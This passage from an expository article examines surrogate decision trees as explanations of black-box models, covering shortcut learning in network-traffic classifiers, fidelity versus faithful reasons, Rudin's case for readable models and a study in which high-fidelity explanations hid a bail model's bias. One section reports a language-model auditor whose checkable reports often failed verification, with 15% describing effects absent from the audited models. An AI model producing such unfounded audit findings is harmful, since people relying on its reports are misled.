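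*Beyond Measurement Metrics* (Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues, 2026) later analyzed the same dataset, looking at the task of identifying which of 15 applications had produced the traffic. It described each connection only by its two port numbers and its protocol. On average, 87% of an application's combinations of these three values occurred in no other application, and these carried 78% of its packets. A model can therefore use the combinations as a shortcut, identifying most of the traffic without learning anything about how the applications behave.

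**Heartbleed attacks.** Heartbleed is a software bug that lets an attacker make a server send back private data from its memory. A random forest trained on the public dataset CIC-IDS-2017 detected these attacks perfectly. Trustee's full tree had 899 nodes, but the version pruned to three branches began with a rule that flagged any connection in which the server sent a packet larger than about 12,000 bytes. When Jacobs and colleagues removed that feature, the total time between the server's packets separated the attacks almost as well. They found in the recordings that the attacker had never closed the connection between messages, which made that total unusually long.

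The researchers generated 1,000 new attacks with the same tool, but closed the connection each time. The forest detected none of them. This confirms that the forest was fragile, but it also counts against the tree's main rule, because the new attacks had similar packet sizes to the old ones and the tree should have flagged them. The useful hypothesis came from removing the top feature and looking again.

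The third model, nPrintML, detected intrusions using 4,480 features, almost all of them single bits from the first five packets of a connection. Its F1 was 0.999 on the same public dataset. The top of its tree tested bits of the "time to live" field, a counter that starts at a value set by the sender's operating system and drops by one at each router. In the dataset, all attacks came from outside the network and all harmless traffic from inside, so the model could tell them apart by this counter. Jacobs and colleagues removed it and other prominent features one after another, retraining each time. When only the bits for one optional header field were left, F1 was still 0.990.

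They then tested the original model on about 4,000 connections from a university campus, split almost equally between denial-of-service attacks, port scans and harmless traffic. The labels came from another detection system, so they may contain errors. The model detected none of the denial-of-service attacks and 14% of the port scans. Averaged over the three classes, it was right 31.5% of the time, slightly worse than giving the same answer for every connection. The tree helped explain the failure on port scans. It identified them by a missing second packet, but most scans on the campus network sent one.

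Jacobs and colleagues studied four more models, which detect unusual network traffic, identify operating systems, identify household devices and choose the quality of streamed video. They describe three of the faults they found in these models as only "likely" or "potential". They could use only models with public code and data, and they warn that their examples don't show how common such faults are.

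### Collecting better data and reading the tree again

*In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) later used Trustee to repair a dataset. It trained four models to detect attackers who guess passwords, using training data from a university campus and test data from cloud servers. All four models had a perfect F1 score on the campus data but did badly on the cloud data.

| Model | Cloud F1, original data | After first change | After second change |
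|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Random forest | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| TabNet (another neural network) | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.95 |

The trees for all four models began with the time-to-live counter. The researchers found that nearly all the machines producing harmless traffic on campus had the same value for it. They collected new data from a more varied set of machines, but scores rose only a little. The new trees began with the amount of data the server could accept at once, which should be only weakly related to an attack. The researchers then slowed the attacks by using a separate connection for each guess, and added more varied harmless traffic. After that, the trees began with features an expert would expect, such as packet sizes, and the cloud scores exceeded 0.9.

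The second change altered several things at once, so it doesn't prove that the server's setting was the only problem. Among the simpler remedies, deleting the suspicious features instead of collecting new data gave cloud scores between 0.55 and 0.91, depending on the model and the round. Collecting more data in the original way gave at most 0.82.

Researchers continue to use Trustee in this field. Kumar and Thing (2024) applied it to deep-learning intrusion detectors on two attack datasets. *Building Trust in Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems Through XAI Methods* (Fu, 2026) used Trustee and SHAP to study a network that detects attacks on a car's internal communications. Both methods showed that the network relied mainly on message timing. This fits its results, since it detected attacks that disturb the timing much better than attacks that preserve it. Both methods also linked one kind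 of attack to the interface the messages arrived on, probably because of how the data had been collected. Although the methods agree, testing whether the network relies on the interface would require sending the same attack through a different one.

### From a suspicious test to a confirmed fault

These studies suggest a procedure:

1. Turn the suspicious test into a prediction about the black box, such as "changing only this feature will change the output for most of these inputs".
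2. Make that change on realistic inputs and run the black box. In the VPN study, the prediction about three bytes failed and a broader one held.
3. Ask whether the behaviour is a fault. This usually takes knowledge from outside the model, such as the physician's.
4. Test the model on data from another setting, where a shortcut should stop working.
5. Repair the data or the model, then extract a new tree, because another shortcut may have taken the place of the old one.

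If changing only one feature of an input changes a model's output, that model uses the feature. Retraining without the feature doesn't test this, because it produces a new model. nPrintML still scored 0.990 when retrained with a single header field, which showed that the dataset contained many shortcuts, but not which ones the original model had used.

Zhao, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *ShortcutCatcher*, argue that explanations, including surrogate trees, show what a model relies on but not whether that reliance is harmful. Their method checks for harm automatically. It removes each of the model's most important features in turn, retrains the model, and tests it on data from a different setting. It then permanently removes the feature whose absence helps most in that setting, and repeats the process. This raised accuracy in new settings by up to three times. The method chooses features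 by importance scores, but it could also test the features in a surrogate tree. It will miss any shortcut that works in both settings.

Suspected faults need checking because many turn out to be wrong. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* measured how often this happened when a language model was the auditor and the surrogates were not trees. The researchers planted one flaw in each of 24 models and left eight others unaltered. The language model, GPT-6 Astra, audited each model three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. But 60% of its 1,089 checkable reports failed a test that the researchers had fixed in advance and ran on the model. Most of the failed reports described real effects that were too small to pass, but 15% of all checkable reports described something the researchers couldn't find in the model. In the 24 runs on unaltered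 models, the first problem listed passed the test only six times.

Claims about patients also need to be checked on new data. The language model listed 601 unexpected relationships in the eight unaltered models. Of these, 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of random pairs of features. Even among the relationships that held in the training data, only a third held in the later patients. The diabetes finding has better support than most because a similar pattern appeared at a second provider.

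### When the tree shows no fault

One confirmed fault shows that a model has a problem, but Jacobs and colleagues stress that a tree with nothing suspicious in it is much weaker evidence that the model is sound. In the study of student grades, three trees had no test for gender, yet their forests' predictions differed between male and female students by 0.25 points on average. One of those gaps, 0.32, was slightly larger than the smallest gap among the forests whose trees did test for gender.

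The password-guessing models had another weakness after the second repair, although their trees looked reasonable and LIME and SHAP showed no obvious shortcuts. When the researchers switched to a different password-guessing program, the average F1 fell to about 0.85. Retraining on attacks from both programs raised it to at least 0.91. No tree grown from the earlier data could have shown this weakness, because that data contained no attacks from the second program.

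A small tree can also omit a rule for a small group, as in the earlier example of self-employed loan applicants. An auditor worried about a particular fault should therefore test the model for it directly, for instance by changing the gender in every record, whether or not the tree splits on gender.

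## When a matching tree gives the wrong reasons

A surrogate tree can leave out a feature that the model uses, as three of the trees for student grades left out gender. It can also test a feature that the model ignores and still match the model's output on nearly every input. Someone who reads such a tree will predict the model's decisions well but give the wrong reasons for them.

### Equal outputs, different features

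Suppose a lender's model refuses anyone who has missed a payment in the past year and approves everyone else. The applicants' records also show who has paid a late fee. Most people who miss a payment pay a fee, though banks sometimes waive it or charge it by mistake. Among 1,000 applicants, 290 have both a missed payment and a fee, 690 have neither, 10 have only a missed payment, and 10 have only a fee. The two features agree for 980 applicants, or 98%.

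A surrogate tree with a single test refuses anyone who has paid a late fee. It agrees with the model on the same 980 applicants, so its fidelity is 98%, but late fees have no effect on the model's decisions.

A tree-growing algorithm with all 1,000 records would choose missed payments, which separate the outputs perfectly, but it may have far fewer records. In a random sample of 60 applicants, there is a 30% chance that the two features agree for everyone, in which case they score equally well as tests. At a deep node with 19 applicants, the chance is 68%. The builder may also have left missed payments off the list of features.

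Testing the tree on more applicants would only make the estimate of 98% more precise. An auditor can expose the error by reversing one feature in every record, leaving the others unchanged, and running both the model and the tree again.

| Feature reversed | Model outputs that change | Tree outputs that change | Fidelity on the new records |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98% |
| Late fee | 0 | 1,000 | 2% |
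| Missed payment | 1,000 | 0 | 2% |

Ten records would have been enough to show this. Each of the 20 original disagreements involves an applicant with a fee or a missed payment but not both, so an auditor who lists the disagreements may spot the problem before changing anything.

That clue disappears if the two features always agree. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) describes a model that tests whether $x_2 \ge 0$ and an explanation that tests whether $x_1 \ge 0$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are perfectly correlated. Fidelity is 100%, and no amount of ordinary data would reveal the difference. But the difference still matters to a refused applicant. If the tree gives the late fee as the reason, she may apply again after persuading her bank to refund it, and the model will refuse her again.

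In one simulation, Mairhöfer and colleagues used data with 20 yes-or-no features, where the correct output depended on an either-or rule that used only the first two. Of the methods they compared, RuleFit, which builds a weighted list of rules, matched the random forest's outputs best, but its choice of features was not much like the forest's. They conclude that high agreement alone doesn't justify treating a method's decisions as the forest's own. The conclusion is right, but this simulation is weak support for it. Their measure counts which features appear in the splits, regardless of their effect on the output, so a short list of rules may score badly just because it leaves out irrelevant features that the forest splits on.

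Few researchers check for this. Dembinsky and colleagues list only three publications that compare the reasons for a surrogate's outputs with those for its model's, against 34 that compare the outputs themselves. One check is to apply SHAP to both models and count how many top features they share. Another is to compare the smallest input changes that would reverse each model's output.

### Many trees that match about equally well

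If several trees match a model about equally well, fidelity is no basis for preferring the tests in one of them. Zhou and colleagues show that this is common. On each of eight datasets, they extracted 100 trees from the same random forest, generating nine times as many inputs as there were training examples. All 100 trees were different on five datasets, and there were 70, 93 and 99 different trees on the other three. Yet trees of this kind typically agreed with the forest on at least 80% of test cases.

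The count of different trees exaggerates the problem a little, because each tree could have up to 31 splits and two trees counted as different if even one threshold differed. The paper's own method, which used up to 500,000 inputs per split, reduced the number of different trees to between 4 and 41, depending on the dataset. On the dataset with 41, the most common tree still appeared in only 13 of 100 runs.

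More queries can't remove the differences between kinds of surrogate. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) warns that equally accurate surrogates can give conflicting explanations of the same system. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) reports a similar result for several kinds of surrogate fitted to the Schelling model, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated. Their SHAP explanations fell into two groups, apparently according to the kind of surrogate. The study concludes that most of its explanations described the surrogate rather than the simulation.

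State and colleagues compare a decision tree trained on census data with a boosted-tree model, which they explain through a surrogate tree. For one person, the decision tree and the surrogate both predict an income above $50,000 and both use capital gains, but the decision tree also uses age and the surrogate uses education. State and colleagues write as if the boosted model itself used education. The surrogate's 92.1% fidelity doesn't establish that it did. Changing the person's education and running the boosted model again would directly test whether education affects its prediction.

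Two conflicting trees can also help an auditor decide where to query the model. Vidal and Ferry note that a program can quickly check whether two trees are equivalent by inspecting their leaves. It looks for a leaf in one tree that overlaps a leaf in the other but has a different output. The trees give different outputs for any input in the overlap, so running the model on one such input shows which tree is wrong. In the lending example, a tree that tests missed payments and a tree that tests late fees give different outputs for anyone with a late fee but no missed payment, so querying the model on one such applicant is enough.

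### Rules too rare to appear

A tree may give the right reasons for most people and miss a rule that affects only a few. Suppose a model has an extra rule that refuses anyone who has lived in the country for less than a year. These people make up 0.5% of applicants, and without the rule the model would approve 60% of them. Omitting the rule lowers a tree's fidelity by only 0.3 percentage points. In a test set of 300 random applicants, there is a 41% chance that the rule changes no one's decision, in which case a tree that omits it but is otherwise perfect would score 100%.

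Searching for an optimal tree can guarantee the omission. If the penalty $\lambda$ for each leaf is 0.01, as in an example from Rudin, an extra leaf must reduce error by at least one percentage point, so the best tree omits a rule that would reduce it by only 0.3 points. Minimum leaf sizes have a similar effect. Mairhöfer and colleagues, for example, generally required each leaf to contain at least 10% of the training examples.

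An auditor can list the groups that matter and query the model on many members of each, however rare they are among applicants. This finds only rules about the listed groups. If a rule applies to only one combination of ten yes-or-no answers, and the auditor picks each answer at random with equal chances, about one query in 1,024 will trigger it.

### Agreement that collapses on new inputs

Features that are correlated in one population may be unrelated in another. Suppose a second lender uses the same model, and 30% of its applicants have a missed payment and 30% have a late fee, independently of each other. The late-fee tree agrees with the model on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of these applicants, instead of 98%.

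Lakkaraju and colleagues measured such drops on real data: bail records from two states, school records from two districts and health records from two counties. In each case, they built explanations of a neural network using data from one place and tested them on data from the other. The table gives fidelity on data from the first place, then on data from the second.

| Explanation | Bail | School | Health |
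|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.81 → 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.68 |
| MUSE | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.79 → 0.61 |
| One robust rule set | 0.64 → 0.61 | 0.65 → 0.63 | 0.73 → 0.69 |
| Several robust rule sets | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.78 |

MUSE, which produces nested if-then rules, is the most tree-like of the older methods, and it had the largest drop. The first figure in each pair comes from the data used to build the explanation, so overfitting may explain part of the drop, though probably not much with thousands of records.

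The last two rows show their own method, ROPE. It looks for the explanation $g$ that agrees best with the model $f$ under the worst of a set of small changes:

$$\min_g\ \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\ \ell\big(g(x+\delta),\, f(x+\delta)\big)\right],$$

where $\Delta$ contains small changes to a few features and $\ell$ measures disagreement. The late-fee tree would score very badly here, since changing one feature is enough to make it disagree with the model.

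For numerical outputs, Lakkaraju and colleagues also prove that if this worst-case disagreement averages at most $\epsilon$, then a small change to one feature moves the explanation's output and the model's output by amounts that differ by at most $2\epsilon$ on average. This follows because the two outputs are within $\epsilon$ of each other on average both before and after the change. For rule sets, however, the algorithm tries only a sample of the permitted changes, so it may underestimate the worst case.

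Robustness involves a tradeoff when the explanation must be short. On the bail data, the single robust rule set started 11 points below MUSE and finished only 2 points above it. Using several rule sets, each for a group of similar people, avoided the loss but gave the reader more rules to read.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Problems like these support Rudin's advice to use readable models for high-stakes decisions from the start. She argues that explanations are bound to be wrong in some cases, that nobody can tell which, and that a readable model is usually about as accurate as the black box.

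The first two premises are too strong. Exact conversion is sometimes possible, and an auditor who can query the model can check its output in any single case. A refused applicant usually can't query the model, so the objection is fair when a company gives explanations without checking them.

Rudin's more important point is that an explanation can match a model's output and still use different features, which checking the output doesn't address. In her example, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through those two factors. A linear model can't reproduce a curved effect of age, and if age and race are correlated, the race term can absorb part of the difference. Her reply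 leaves open whether the scores treat racial groups fairly. She suggests calling models like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, which would be more accurate for most surrogate trees too.

The premise about accuracy is harder to test. Rudin describes a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, where the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped the team correct the data, which improved performance much more than switching algorithms did. But the gap between the networks and the simpler models was larger in Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease test and Eshbaugh's insurance test.

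Rudin could answer that these comparisons use weak readable models, as she does when she objects to comparing CART, from 1984, with a deep network from 2018. That is reasonable, but it makes her premise hard to refute, since someone can always say that a better readable model exists but hasn't been found. She allows that some high-stakes application might need a black box, but says she hasn't encountered one in healthcare, criminal justice, energy or finance. Her experience is good evidence for tables of named quantities but much weaker evidence for tasks that involve ordinary language, where no readable model performs nearly as well as a large language model.

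Rudin proposes two possible rules for high-stakes decisions. One would ban a black box whenever a readable model performs equally well. The other would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The second is easier to defend because it doesn't assume how well readable models perform, and it would produce the evidence that this debate lacks.

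Some of her objections apply even to a perfect explanation. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, many of which people enter by hand. If 1% of entries contain a typing error and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms will contain at least one. The scores for those forms would be calculated from wrong data, even if the explanations of them were faithful.

### A wrong tree can still be useful

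An auditor can use a tree to decide what to test without believing its reasons. The three bytes in the Trustee study's VPN tree turned out not to matter, but the tree led the researchers to the header data. Rudin herself gives this use some support. She describes a network that used the word "portable" on X-ray images, which reveals the type of machine rather than anything about the patient, and writes that an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have exposed the problem.

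Bewley and Lawry accept that observing a black box from outside is "inherently limited" and use trees to find behaviour worth investigating. Their spacecraft-landing task is symmetric, so a good agent should behave the same way on both sides. In paths simulated from their tree, the craft returned directly to upright when it tilted one way but tended to swing past upright when it tilted the other. They take this as further evidence that the agent is asymmetric. Starting the agent itself in pairs of mirror-image states would test this, and a wrong tree would waste only a few simulated flights.

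This defence works only if someone runs the test, and a judge or loan officer who receives a tree as an explanation will usually accept it as fact.

### How people react to high-fidelity explanations

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested whether high-fidelity explanations can lead people to trust a model they would otherwise reject. They recruited 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, and asked which of 37 features a bail model should use. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender, and most wanted to include previous jail terms and previous failures to appear in court.

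Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two features the students wanted. The model was a readable set of rules, so they could show it to people and measure how many would trust it knowing how it worked. They randomly assigned 41 of the students to see either the model or one of three explanations of it, and asked the students whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

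| What the students saw | Race and gender shown | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | No | 98.2% | 88% |

The students' written reasons confirmed that race and gender drove their answers. Someone can therefore choose a high-fidelity explanation that makes a biased model look fair. The researchers had warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but the warning didn't prevent this.

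With only about ten students per group, the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance, but the difference between roughly 10% and at least 70% is too large for that. The question also described the explanation as the work of "state-of-the-art ML", which may have raised trust in every group. The participants were law students answering an online question rather than judges deciding real cases, but they had to make the same judgment that an explanation is supposed to help a court make.

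No one would have spotted the problem from the fidelity scores. The explanation that disclosed race and gender scored highest, but only 0.7 points above the one that 88% of students trusted. A person who sees a single explanation with a fidelity of 98.2% has no reason to suspect that another would change their mind.

Letting people ask questions may help. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave the other six students an interactive version that could show, for example, how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model, though with so few students the 95% interval for that proportion runs from about 3% to 56%.

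### Evidence for a claim about reasons

"The model refused her because of the missed payment" can mean two things, which need different evidence. It can mean that the model's output depends on that feature, or that the model computes its output in a certain way, for instance by checking payments before income.

Changing the inputs is the most direct test of dependence, and it needs only query access. Its main weakness is that changing one feature at a time can miss a feature the model depends on. Suppose the lender's model refuses anyone with a missed payment or a late fee. For the 290 applicants with both, removing only one doesn't change the decision, so an auditor who tries each change separately could conclude that neither feature matters. Removing both reverses the decision, but with 20 yes-or-no features, there are 190 pairs to try for each applicant and more than a million combinations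 of changes.

Some changes also produce impossible records, and we may learn little about real people from the model's output on those. Nearly three quarters of Burger's noisy census records were impossible. Auditors can also change only the model's inputs. If a model doesn't receive race, reversing race in the records won't affect its output, even if postcode and income together carry much of the same information.

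If a proof shows that the tree and the model give the same output on every possible input, then their outputs depend on the features in the same way, and changing any combination of features affects both identically. But the proof doesn't show how the model reaches its output, because trees that test the same conditions in different orders can be equivalent, as in the pole-balancing example. Such proofs are also hard to get, though Vidal and Ferry point out that the difficulty depends on the kinds of model involved, and comparing two trees is one of the easy cases.

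Researchers need access to a model's internals to support a claim about how it computes. They can switch off or replace part of a network and see whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. In the Othello study, the network still predicted legal moves accurately after trees replaced many of its neurons, which is better evidence than a match between outputs. However, other parts of a network may do the same job as the part being tested, and the label given to a unit may not describe what it detects. Even in Pando, the planted rules determine how the models behave but don't establish how they compute that behavior.

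Even with full access to a model, an accurate explanation may be long. Anyone with a random forest can read every split in it, but Mairhöfer and colleagues' forests had 500 trees each. One of their methods picks the single tree most like the others. In the classification simulations, this method came closest to matching the forest's use of features, but its trees had 25 to 76 splits, while those from most of the other methods had fewer than ten. In two of the three simulations, it also included most of the irrelevant features. Mairhöfer and colleagues count this against the method, which makes sense if the goal is to learn about the data. For an auditor, it is a correct finding, because the chosen tree is part of the forest, so the forest does split on those features.
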